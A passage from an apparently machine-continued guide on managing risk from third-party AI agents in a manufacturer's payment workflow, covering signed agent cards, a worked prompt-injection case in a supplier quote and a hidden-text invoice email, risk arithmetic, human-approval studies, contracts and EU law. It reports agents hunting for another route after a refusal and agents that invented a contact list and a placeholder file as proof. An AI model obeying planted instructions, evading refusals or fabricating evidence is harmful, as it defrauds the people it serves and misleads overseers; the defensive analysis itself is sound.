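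Even honest feedback can also mislead, because an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy jobs. A seller could deliver 200 orders of $50 without a fault and then disappear with a payment of $50,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which notes this problem, therefore distinguishes an agent's public reputation from the level of trust a particular customer requires for a particular job. The manufacturer could accept the seller's record as sufficient for another $50 order but ignore it for a large one.

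A large enough stake avoids this problem. Suppose a seller gains G by cheating but loses a deposit D if the marketplace upholds a complaint, which happens with probability q. The deposit makes cheating unprofitable only if q × D > G. With a gain of $8,000 and an even chance of a successful complaint, the deposit has to exceed $16,000. Few honest sellers would tie up that much money for one order, and someone still has to judge the complaint fairly. A deposit also won't deter a fraudster who has taken over an honest seller's agent, because the honest seller loses the money. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a review of this research, finds that most work on staking, reputation and similar mechanisms still consists of proposals, local protocols or single prototypes.

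Constraint is the only one of the six that doesn't depend on learning something about the seller. It fits Reid and colleagues' advice to assume that an unknown counterparty may be hostile. The manufacturer could start with a small order, pay on delivery, and require a checkable credential so that it knows whom to sue. Paying on delivery would turn away some honest sellers that want payment in advance, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff when dealing with strangers.

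### What a signed agent card proves

Each A2A agent has an agent card, a file that gives its name, provider, address, skills and sign-in method. Other agents read the card to decide whether to send that agent a task. Lotfi and colleagues report that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, so the manufacturer may well come across these cards.

An agent's card lists the skills it claims to have, but Lotfi and colleagues note that the protocol does not test whether it has them. A malicious agent could therefore advertise a skill, receive sensitive work and return invented results. The provider can sign the card, and a valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key issued exactly this text. If someone the manufacturer trusts confirms that the key belongs to the parts supplier, the card is also evidence of who runs the agent.

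The signature leaves several things unproved:

- The skills on the card may be exaggerated or false.
- The software behind the address may have changed since the provider signed the card.
- The agent may have no authority to agree a price for the company.
- The agent's later messages need their own protection, because the signature covers only the card.

The manufacturer's own agent also reads the descriptions on a card, so a dishonest provider could put an instruction there and sign it. The manufacturer should therefore have a program extract the few fields it needs and keep the rest away from the model.

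Lotfi and colleagues identify another weakness in A2A, which groups related messages under a shared identifier but doesn't define who owns the conversation. An authenticated agent that obtains the identifier could join in, read the history or add something that misleads later tasks. Much of the protocol's security guidance is optional, so two companies can both follow A2A and protect their conversations differently. The paper sets out research problems and doesn't measure how many real systems have these weaknesses. The manufacturer can ask the parts supplier whether its software checks who is joining a conversation, and test this with a second account.

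### A quote from the sales agent

Suppose the manufacturer lets its purchasing agent compare quotes and place orders under the same $10,000 limit that applies to payments. The sales agent sends the quote for rubber seals, with a quantity of 500, a unit price of $4.00 and a delivery date of 04/07/2027. The quote ends with a note that the supplier has changed banks and a request to have the record updated before ordering. A fraudster posing as a customer planted this text by writing to the sales agent.

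| Check | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Account and signature | Both are valid | The quote goes to the next check |
| Permitted messages | This account may send quotes but not changes of bank | A program removes the note and sends it to staff |
| Format | The unit is missing and the date is ambiguous | The program returns the quote for correction |
| Corrected quote | 5,000 single seals at $4.00 each, delivered by 2027-07-04 | The program calculates a total of $20,000 |
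| Past orders | The price matches the usual $40 for ten | The quote goes to the purchasing agent |
| Origin label | The figures come from another company | The agent may compare the quote with others but can't change any record because of it |
| Fresh authorisation | The total is above $10,000 | A buyer checks the order and approves it |

The first check passes even though the fraudster has misled the sales agent. The format check also matters for the approval, because without the unit the order looked like a $2,000 purchase, which the purchasing agent could have placed without asking anyone.

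An employee calls the supplier about the note, using the phone number already on file. The supplier hasn't changed banks, and it learns from the call that someone has been tampering with its agent. Until the supplier finds the cause, the manufacturer should treat the agent's other recent quotes as doubtful, including those that passed every check.

The whole process takes one extra exchange between the agents, a phone call and a few minutes of the buyer's time. It wouldn't catch a supplier that sent a well-formed quote for seals it didn't have. The manufacturer can protect itself against that the same way it would with a human salesperson, by paying after the seals arrive.

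## Calculating combined risk and limiting the damage

Some attacks will get past even good checks on messages. To decide which further defences are worth paying for, the manufacturer's analyst estimates how likely a fraudulent payment is and how much it would cost. She first guesses each agent's chance of being compromised within a year. An agent counts as compromised if an outsider controls what it does or reports, whether through tampered software, stolen credentials or planted instructions.

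### How likely a fraudulent payment is

The reach graph shows which compromised agents could let a thief steal a payment. The purchasing agent approves payments and the bank-details agent can change where they go, so a thief who controls either one can always reach the money. A thief who controls the invoice reader or the sales agent can reach it only if the purchasing agent acts on false messages from that agent, and the analyst puts the chance of that at 40%.

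| Agent | Chance of compromise in a year | Chance that it then reaches payments | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Bank-details agent | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Invoice reader | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Sales agent | 15% | 40% | 6% |

If the compromises are independent, the chance that none of the four agents is compromised is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 74.2%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 25.8%. With the figures in the last column, the chance that no route to the money succeeds is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.94, or 87.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 12.4%.

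This assumes that staff phone the supplier whenever the invoice reader reports a change of bank. Without those calls, a compromised reader could always redirect a payment through the bank-details agent, and the total would rise to 17.9%.

The analyst compares two remedies. Replacing the start-up with a supplier whose reader has a 2% chance of compromise lowers the total to 9.5%. Keeping the start-up but adopting strict message formats lowers it to 4.2%, if the formats cut the purchasing agent's obedience from 40% to 5%, as she assumes. The formats lower the risk more because they protect against both the reader and the sales agent, which the manufacturer can't replace.

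The 5% has to be the chance for a whole attack, not for each message. If the purchasing agent obeys 5% of false messages and a fraudster sends ten, the chance that it obeys at least one is about 40%, which is no better than before.

### How much it would cost

Suppose staff check the agent's payments against the company's orders after every 20 payments. If each payment is limited to $10,000, a thief could take at most $200,000 before a review. A $1,000 limit would reduce this to $20,000. If there is at most one incident a year and the thief takes the full amount, the expected yearly loss is that amount multiplied by the chance of an incident that year.

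| Remedy | Chance that some route succeeds | Expected loss with a $10,000 limit | Expected loss with a $1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | $24,900 | $2,490 |
| Replace the start-up | 9.5% | $19,100 | $1,910 |
| Strict message formats | 4.2% | $8,400 | $840 |
| Both | 3.8% | $7,600 | $760 |

The lower limit saves more than either remedy, and it also reduces how much the remedies save. Replacing the start-up saves about $5,800 a year with the $10,000 limit but only about $580 with the $1,000 limit, which may not cover the cost of switching. There could still be other reasons to switch, such as the risk that the start-up leaks invoices.

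The limit also creates work for staff, who have to approve every larger invoice. Reviewing after every ten payments would halve the maximum loss without changing what the agent may approve.

Neither limit covers payments that staff approve. If a compromised bank-details agent redirected one such payment of $200,000, its 1% chance of compromise would add $2,000 to the $2,490 expected yearly loss in the table. The payment system should therefore hold any payment to a recently changed account until someone has phoned the supplier. The hold must be in the payment system because a compromised agent could ignore its own settings.

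The manufacturer may also get some money back. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats recovery as the chance of detecting the harm multiplied by the chance of then undoing it. If the manufacturer has a 50% chance of noticing in time and would then recover an average of 60% of the money, it recovers 30% overall, and the average loss from an incident falls from $200,000 to $140,000. But a capable attacker may hide the evidence and move quickly, so recovery is likely to be lowest when the theft is largest.

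### When one fault affects several agents

The calculation treats each compromise as independent, but a breach at a model provider or cloud service that the purchasing agent and the invoice reader share could compromise both at once.

Suppose such a breach has a 1% chance of happening each year, and this chance is already included in each agent's risk. The chance that both agents are compromised in the same year rises from 0.2% to about 1.1%. The chance that an attacker reaches the money by some route falls slightly, from 12.4% to 12.1%, because more of the compromises happen in the same year.

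Shared faults therefore do the most harm where the manufacturer relies on one agent to check another. If a payment required both agents to agree on the amount, a thief would need to control both, and the shared provider would make a takeover of both more than five times as likely.

The analyst can also calculate bounds without assuming that the routes are independent. The chance that at least one route succeeds is between 6%, the chance of the most likely route, and 13%, the sum of all four chances. With the $10,000 limit, the expected loss is between $12,000 and $26,000.

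| Remedy | If independent | Range without assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 6% to 13% |
| Replace the start-up | 9.5% | 6% to 9.8% |
| Strict message formats | 4.2% | 2% to 4.3% |

In the most extreme case, replacing the start-up doesn't reduce the combined risk, because attacks through the reader succeed only in years when attacks through the sales agent also succeed. Strict formats reduce the risk in every case, since the highest risk estimate with them is lower than the lowest estimate with no changes.

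Agents built on different models may still fail together. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. It measured how similar two models were by compressing together their answers to other prompts, since shared patterns make the combined text compress better. On a scale where 0 is the agreement on wrong answers expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar fifth of pairs averaged about 0.17 and the least similar fifth about 0.09. Choosing dissimilar models was therefore associated with about half as much shared error beyond chance, but didn't eliminate it. The models answered questions without tools,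 so the results may not carry over to agents.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher figures. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. These figures are good evidence that failures overlap, but the analyst can't use any of them directly in her calculation.

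Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several model families. A fraudster who finds such a strategy could use it against several of the manufacturer's agents.

### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Where it comes from | What happens if it is different |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit and payments between reviews | The manufacturer's own settings | The expected loss changes in proportion |
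| Obedience of 40%, or 5% with strict formats | Tests in the isolated copy | Strict formats beat replacing the start-up if obedience falls below about 27% |
| Purchasing agent's 2% | A guess, informed by knowledge of its code | At 10%, the total is 19.6%, or 12.0% with strict formats |
| Bank-details agent's 1% | A guess, informed by the vendor's evidence | At 5%, the total is 16.0% |
| Invoice reader's 10% | A guess, informed by the start-up's evidence | At 20%, the total is 16.1% |
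| Sales agent's 15% | Almost entirely a guess | At 30%, the total is 18.0% |
| Independence | An assumption | The total is between 6% and 13% |

The analyst can use tests to estimate how often the purchasing agent obeys a false message, although a skilled attacker may succeed more often than the tester. Each agent's yearly chance of being compromised is much harder to estimate. Competitions measure the share of attempts that succeed, but the analyst would also need to know how many attempts each agent will face in a year.

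The guesses affect the total risk more than they affect the choice of remedy. Strict formats are the better remedy whatever figure she uses for the sales agent, because they cut the risk through the reader itself to 0.5%, compared with 0.8% if the manufacturer replaces the start-up. The purchasing agent's figure matters more for deciding what to do next. If its chance of compromise is really 10%, most of the risk left after adopting the formats comes from the manufacturer's own agent, and better suppliers won't reduce it.

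More elaborate methods still involve guesswork. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) shows how to calculate the risk left along a single path, but notes that its theorem doesn't yet cover the overlapping controls found in systems with several agents.

### Limits that hold after a compromise

A limit on each payment isn't enough, because a thief can split a $10,000 theft into ten payments of $1,000. The payment system should also cap the total amount paid and the number of payments between reviews. An hourly limit gives staff time to react. With at most five payments an hour, a thief would need more than three hours to make 20.

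The software has to deduct each payment from the total before releasing it, or two simultaneous payments could both pass. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies this idea to other kinds of damage. Each agent gets a damage budget that, like delegated rights, can't grow as agents pass a task on. If an attacker takes over an agent, the damage can't exceed what that agent's remaining budget and permissions allow. But someone has to decide how much of the budget each action uses. This is simple for a payment but much harder for a changed account number, because the change can redirect many later payments.

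Separate environments stop a thief from moving directly between agents. The purchasing agent should run on a part of the network that the other agents can't enter. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, so a compromised agent can't erase the evidence. Isolation takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone has to configure each new capability for an isolated coding agent. Isolation also leaves the intended connections open, so a false message from the reader would still arrive.

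Separation of duties means that no single agent can complete a risky action. The six agencies suggest using separate agents for coordinating, reading and acting. They also suggest requiring several agents to approve a moderately risky action, and a person as well for a high-stakes one. The manufacturer's agents had separate jobs when the $8,000 fraud went through, but none of them checked the account number independently.

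Agents also need a safe way to stop. The agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person by default when they are uncertain. During an attack, switching off only the invoice reader would leave its false messages in the purchasing agent's queue. Staff should first freeze outgoing payments, then disable the purchasing agent, then find out which messages and records are false. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent also shut down any agents it has started, and that each agent have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

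Human approval is most useful just before an action that nobody can undo. A short delay before actions take effect can reduce the number of such actions. For example, if the payment system sends approved payments once a day, staff can cancel a false one until the batch goes out.

### Whether human approval holds up at volume

The largest test here comes from Anthropic, a supplier with an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

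Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most manual approvals with the classifier. The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% fits other evidence about repeated requests. In a sample of 290 reports of agents damaging files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often approval works.

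Adding a person to an automatic check may help little if both look at the same information. In Anthropic's study, people refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who phones the supplier adds more, because they get information that the agent and the classifier don't have.

Better approval screens may help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send a harmless-looking file to the right auditor, but it had built the file from the full invoice data. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

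| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and volunteers using the best screen still let through nearly a quarter of unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, so staff who see one fraud in 1,000 invoices may do worse.

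Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic gate that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions. With one agent, the gate reduced the number of runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, but the agent completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. When some of the agent's activity records were missing, the share of harmless tasks it completed fell to 76.7%.

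These results suggest roughly how much approval might save the manufacturer. If staff caught 13.6% of false payments, the expected loss would fall only from $24,900 to about $21,500. If they caught 75.8%, as with the best screen, it would fall to about $6,000. Approving a payment is a different task from approving computer commands, so the manufacturer should measure its own rate. The benefit could also be larger, because catching one false payment may lead staff to stop the rest.

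An approver can't rely on the agent to reveal a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. In some scenarios, experts were more susceptible than other participants. Li and colleagues conclude that warnings should interrupt the work and be easy to verify. If a supplier's account has changed, for example, the approval screen could show the supplier's phone number already on file.

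The manufacturer should also limit how many approvals each person handles. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers miss 6 of 10 invoices with planted errors, the manufacturer has a reason to lower the workload or the payment limit.

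A refusal should stop the whole task, not just one request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. It also recommends showing whether an action can be undone, which would help staff focus on payments that can't be undone.

### One supplier or many

Using several suppliers gives attackers more places to start, but using one lets a single fault affect everything. Suppose the manufacturer could get its three agents from one supplier or three, and each supplier has a 5% yearly chance of a breach that compromises every agent it provides.

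| | One supplier | Three independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent compromised | 5% | 14.3% |
| All three compromised | 5% | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| Average number compromised in a year | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If any one of the three agents can cause the loss alone, buying them all from one supplier is safer than using three. Three suppliers are much safer if a thief has to compromise all three agents. If each compromised agent adds the same amount of damage, the expected loss is the same either way, but using a single supplier concentrates it in a few very bad years.

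Real suppliers differ in quality and are rarely fully independent. A second supplier with a 15% chance of a breach could add more risk than it removes, and two suppliers may rent the same model. Even agents on different models can mislead each other. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies shared files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

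For most of its agents, the manufacturer has more reason to limit the number of suppliers than to increase it, because a single compromised agent can lead to a false payment. The exception is an agent that checks the purchasing agent, which should come from a different supplier and run on a different model. It should compare each invoice with the original order rather than with another agent's report.

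## Contracts, legal duties and who bears the loss

Payment limits cap what the manufacturer can lose. Whether it can pass any of that loss to someone else depends mostly on its contracts and less on the law.

### What each clause is for

A contract can get the manufacturer an earlier warning, better evidence and sometimes money, but it can't stop a prompt injection. The manufacturer could ask the start-up for the following clauses.

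| Clause | Failure it addresses | Possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The start-up switches to a model that is easier to mislead | 14 days' notice of a new model, tool or tool description, and same-day notice of urgent fixes |
| List of fourth parties | A breach at a company the manufacturer has never heard of exposes its invoices | A current list, with notice of additions |
| Access to logs | The two companies disagree about what the reader reported | A record of each email, model version and report, kept for a year |
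| Permission to test | A test attack breaches the start-up's terms of use | A test account and agreed rules |
| Incident deadline | Thieves use stolen tokens for days before customers hear | Notice within 24 hours of suspecting a breach |
| Help with withdrawal | The service closes but its tokens still open the mailbox | A list of every token and connection, and help in revoking them |
| Return of data | Old invoices stay on the start-up's servers | Return in a usable format, then deletion, including by fourth parties |
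| Liability | The loss is far larger than the subscription fee | A higher cap for security failures, backed by insurance |

The deadline for reporting an incident should run from the first reasonable suspicion of a breach. If it runs from the day the start-up confirms the breach, the start-up can investigate for weeks without telling anyone. Notice of a change is of little use unless the manufacturer can retest the reader and end the contract without a penalty if it fails.

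Infosecurity Magazine also recommends that the contract set out how to undo an agent's changes. The manufacturer needs this most for its bank-details agent, where the contract should require the vendor to help restore the previous account numbers after a false edit.

### Clauses that suppliers resist

There seems to be no published survey of which clauses agent suppliers refuse, but ordinary software contracts give a fair idea. Software suppliers usually resist unlimited liability and often cap what they will pay at about a year's fees. Many also refuse individual audits, test attacks on systems that other customers share, and advance notice of every update. Some of these refusals are reasonable, since a supplier that runs one version for 5,000 customers can't hold back an update for one of them, and its raw logs may contain other customers' data.

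Other clauses are easier to get. Where a supplier processes personal data for a customer, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires a contract that covers subprocessors and the return or deletion of the data. The supplier must also report personal data breaches to the customer "without undue delay". These duties don't cover a fault that exposes no personal data, such as a model change that makes the reader easier to mislead.

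A small buyer usually has to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere, but it has some options:

- It can ask whether the supplier has a version of its contract for banks, which often includes audit and exit terms that the standard version lacks.
- It can pay monthly, so that leaving is cheap.
- It can keep its own copy of every email the reader receives and every report it sends.
- It can ask for a higher liability cap for security failures alone, which a supplier is more likely to accept than unlimited liability.

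The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to reconsider a deployment if the contract leaves gaps. If a supplier's agent lacks security features such as logs of its tool calls, an organisation can choose another product, build its own or restrict the agent's access to sensitive data. The framework reports that the drug company MSD, by default, confines agents built into purchased software to that software. This requires no negotiation, but MSD gives up some of the automation that connected agents could provide.

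A generous liability clause may also be worth little. If a start-up with $200,000 in the bank promises to cover losses of $1 million, the promise depends on its insurance, so the manufacturer should ask for proof of the policy.

### Rules shared with a counterparty

The parts supplier isn't selling the manufacturer an agent, so a software contract doesn't fit. The two companies need to agree on rules for how their agents deal with each other. Reid and colleagues recommend several terms for such agreements, which the companies could apply as follows.

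The agreement defines words such as "order", "delivery" and "authorise payment", and states whether a quote is an offer or an estimate. It can also specify units, a date format and a confirmation step to prevent a mix-up like the one over the rubber seals.

Either company can cancel an order above $5,000 within 24 hours. During that time, the supplier shouldn't cut material and the manufacturer shouldn't pay. The supplier may object that the manufacturer could use the time to look for a lower price. Allowing cancellation only for an error or a compromised agent would prevent this, but the companies would then have to agree on what counts as an error.

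The agreement names an arbitrator for disputes and specifies which records count as evidence, such as the signed messages and each company's log. Without these terms, each company can insist that its own agent acted correctly.

Once a year, the companies run a joint exercise in which they connect test copies of their agents and treat one as compromised. The parts supplier is more likely to lend its sales agent if the manufacturer's agents face the same tests. The companies can also rehearse whom to call and which connection to cut.

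A company with 300 small suppliers doesn't have time to negotiate these terms with each one. It could instead publish one set of rules on its supplier portal and accept agents only from suppliers that agree to them.

### Why one side can't undo a payment or a data transfer

In an ordinary bank transfer, the manufacturer's bank debits the manufacturer's account and tells the recipient's bank to credit the recipient. The manufacturer's bank can't then take the money back on its own, because the recipient's account is at another bank. It can ask that bank to return the money, but the recipient's bank generally needs its customer's consent or a legal reason to do so. By then the recipient may have moved the money. Card payments and direct debits have refund procedures, but these also depend on other companies.

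Data is harder to recover because the recipient keeps a copy. If the purchasing agent sends a competitor's quote to the sales agent, the manufacturer can delete its own message, but the supplier still has the price. Reid and colleagues suggest having agents work with placeholders, which separate software replaces with real values only when the recipient is authorised to receive them.

A company that cancels a deal without the other party's agreement may be liable. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange had broken its contract by cancelling trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs were deterministic, meaning that they always did the same thing with the same input. A language model can take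 an action that no programmer foresaw, so it isn't clear how a court would apply this reasoning to a sales agent that runs on one.

### What the law required in late 2026

| Rules | Whom they bind | From when | Whether they cover a bought agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Providers of high-risk AI systems and companies that supply parts of them | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | Only if the agent is high-risk or part of a high-risk system |
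| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly companies that make software or hardware for the EU market | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Usually if the customer installs it, usually not if it is only a remote service |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms, and their technology suppliers through contracts | 17 January 2025 | Usually, if a financial firm buys it as a continuing service |
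| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published 22 January 2026, latest version May 2026 | Yes |

The AI Act requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component in it (current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*). The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, except suppliers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office may publish free template terms for some of these contracts.

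Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. An agent that only reads invoices probably isn't high-risk. But if the manufacturer started using the reader to rank job applications that arrive by email, this change of purpose could make the manufacturer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The start-up would then normally have to hand over technical documents, explain known failures and give access for testing. It would have none of these duties if it had clearly stated that customers must not turn the reader into a high-risk system, so the manufacturer should check for such a statement before using an agent for a new purpose.

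The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that law to 27 July 2026. Until the duties apply, a buyer that wants this kind of help has to get it by contract.

The Cyber Resilience Act (official text on EUR-Lex) requires a company that builds third-party components, including open-source ones, into a product to take care that they don't weaken the product's security. If the company finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and deal with the problem in its own product. It must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A company that is closing and can no longer comply must try to warn its users beforehand, which matters to anyone who buys from start-ups.

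When a company learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. The same two deadlines apply to severe security incidents. The company must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this, so a buyer needs one in its contract.

Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how the supplier delivers it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidance, the Act covers software packaged for installation but generally not an application used only through a web browser. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice*, remote processing counts as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the processing software or had it developed under its responsibility.

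The invoice reader runs entirely on the start-up's servers, so it is probably outside the Act. If the start-up also supplied a mail plug-in that depended on those servers, both could be covered. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that the guidance isn't binding, though the authorities are likely to follow it.

**DORA** is an EU regulation that applies to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms. It covers digital services that a firm receives continuously, which would include a hosted invoice reader, although it doesn't mention AI agents. Article 30 requires contracts for such services to cover termination, subcontracting, the location and return of data, and help during incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period when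 the firm leaves. A bank's supplier therefore can't refuse these terms and keep the business. DORA doesn't protect the manufacturer, but Article 30 is a useful checklist for its own contracts.

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework in January. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The revision added the use of third-party products as a factor in assessing risk. Under the framework, which covers both bought and in-house agents, organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. It creates no new legal duties, so a buyer can't sue a supplier for ignoring it.

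### Who pays for a false invoice

Suppose a fraudster registers with the manufacturer as a cleaning company, does one small job, waits six months and then sends an email that looks like an advertisement. Hidden text in the email leads the invoice reader to report a $9,000 invoice that does not exist, and the purchasing agent pays it even though there was no order. The manufacturer could try to recover the money from several parties.

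| Party | Evidence the manufacturer needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster | The original email, the payment record and proof that it owed nothing | The company may be empty and its owner untraceable |
| The banks | The payment record and the time the manufacturer reported the fraud | The manufacturer's own agent approved the payment |
| The start-up | The email, the reader's report, the version in use and the contract | The contract may not promise resistance to hidden instructions, and it may cap liability |
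| The model provider | Evidence that a fault in the model caused the false report | The manufacturer has no contract with it |
| The insurer | The policy, a timeline and proof of the loss | The policy may cover only fraud that deceives an employee |

The manufacturer should call its bank first, because the money becomes harder to recover as it moves. It should also save the email, the report and both agents' logs before anyone restarts or updates the agents. A signed report from the reader would prove what the start-up's software sent, but not whether the start-up had been careless.

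The start-up will probably reply that no language model resists every injection and that the manufacturer should have compared the invoice with an order. Both points are reasonable. The manufacturer's case is much stronger if the contract promised a specific protection, such as removing hidden text before the model reads an email, and the manufacturer can prove from the logs that it was switched off. If the contract promised only "reasonable security", a court would have to decide what is reasonable for an agent.

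Suppose the bank recovers $2,000 of a $9,000 false payment. The manufacturer pays the start-up $300 a month, and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, or $3,600. Even if the start-up pays the full $3,600, the manufacturer loses $3,400 plus its legal costs. If the manufacturer's insurance policy has a $5,000 deductible, the insurer pays nothing. For a false payment of $200,000, the same cap would cover less than 2% of the loss.

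The statutes don't help much. Article 25 and the Cyber Resilience Act probably don't cover the reader, and DORA doesn't apply because the manufacturer isn't a financial firm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it compensates people, not companies. A negligence claim against the model provider would also be difficult, because many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial losses when the companies have no contract with each other.

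Companies and insurers were already disputing losses from false invoices before AI agents came into use. In 2016, a US federal appeals court held that the oil company Apache couldn't claim under its computer-fraud cover after staff changed a supplier's bank details at a fraudster's request. In 2018, another appeals court allowed American Tooling Center to claim after it paid a fraudster posing as a supplier. Both courts had to consider whether the fraudster's emails directly caused the loss, given that employees had acted in between.

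No court seems to have ruled on a case in which agents, rather than employees, were deceived into making a payment. So it is unsettled whether an insurance policy that covers a deceived employee also covers a misled agent, whether a bank may treat such a payment as authorised, and how much care a supplier must take against prompt injection. The manufacturer can at least settle the insurance question for itself by asking its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers payments approved by software.

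## Monitoring, reassessing and removing third-party agents

An insurer's written confirmation, like a contract or a test result, can go out of date as soon as the start-up changes the invoice reader.

### Why an approval goes out of date

Suppose the manufacturer approves the reader in January. In March the start-up moves it to a cheaper model, which reads invoices just as well but is more likely to follow hidden instructions. In May it adds a feature that answers suppliers' questions by email. In June it switches to a new hosting company, and in August it asks for access to the whole mailbox. Each change looks minor, but by September a product that was approved as read-only is sending emails to outsiders.

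In the webcast covered by SC Media, Ben-Ari recommended reviews that run continuously or start when something changes. Marpet called policies that permit only certain companies' models "relics" and argued for rules about behaviour instead. The manufacturer can apply this advice by listing the conditions of each approval. For example, the reader could stay approved only while it reads one folder, sends no email, uses the named model provider and reports to two agents. A change in any of these would trigger a review.

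| Change | How the manufacturer might notice | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | A notice, a release note or a shift in repeated test results | Send the hostile test emails again |
| The supplier adds agent features to approved software | Release notes or a new switch in the administrator settings | Keep the feature off until someone has classed it |
| The supplier changes its own suppliers | A new name on the subprocessor list | Ask what the new company can see |
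| The agent gets wider access | A new request for consent, or a difference between this month's scopes and last month's | Refuse or remove the extra scope |
| The manufacturer connects the agent to something new | A new arrow in the reach graph | Trace the agent's reach again |
| A company in the chain has a breach or changes owner | A notice or a news report | Start the removal procedure, or ask who now holds the data |

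The security analyst can't review every update. If each of her 40 suppliers releases one a week, her ten days a year allow about two minutes per update. She can leave most updates to automatic tests and review only those that change the model, access or fourth parties of an agent that can affect payments.

Repeating a test can reveal an unannounced change of model, though it may take a while. Suppose the reader normally gets 96% of invoices right, and the analyst sends the same 50 to her test account each week. Six or more errors would occur by chance in only about 1.4% of weeks, so she can treat that many as an alarm. If a new model lowers accuracy to 90%, the alarm has a 38% chance of going off each week, so she would wait between two and three weeks on average. The test would miss a model that reads invoices equally well but follows hidden instructions more readily, so the weekly batch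 should also include some hostile emails.

### Reconstructing an action across companies

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe several agents wrongly approving a payment together, with fragmented logs that hide which step caused the error. The problem is worse when the agents come from different companies, because no single investigator can open all the logs. An investigator would need six records to explain the $8,000 fraud.

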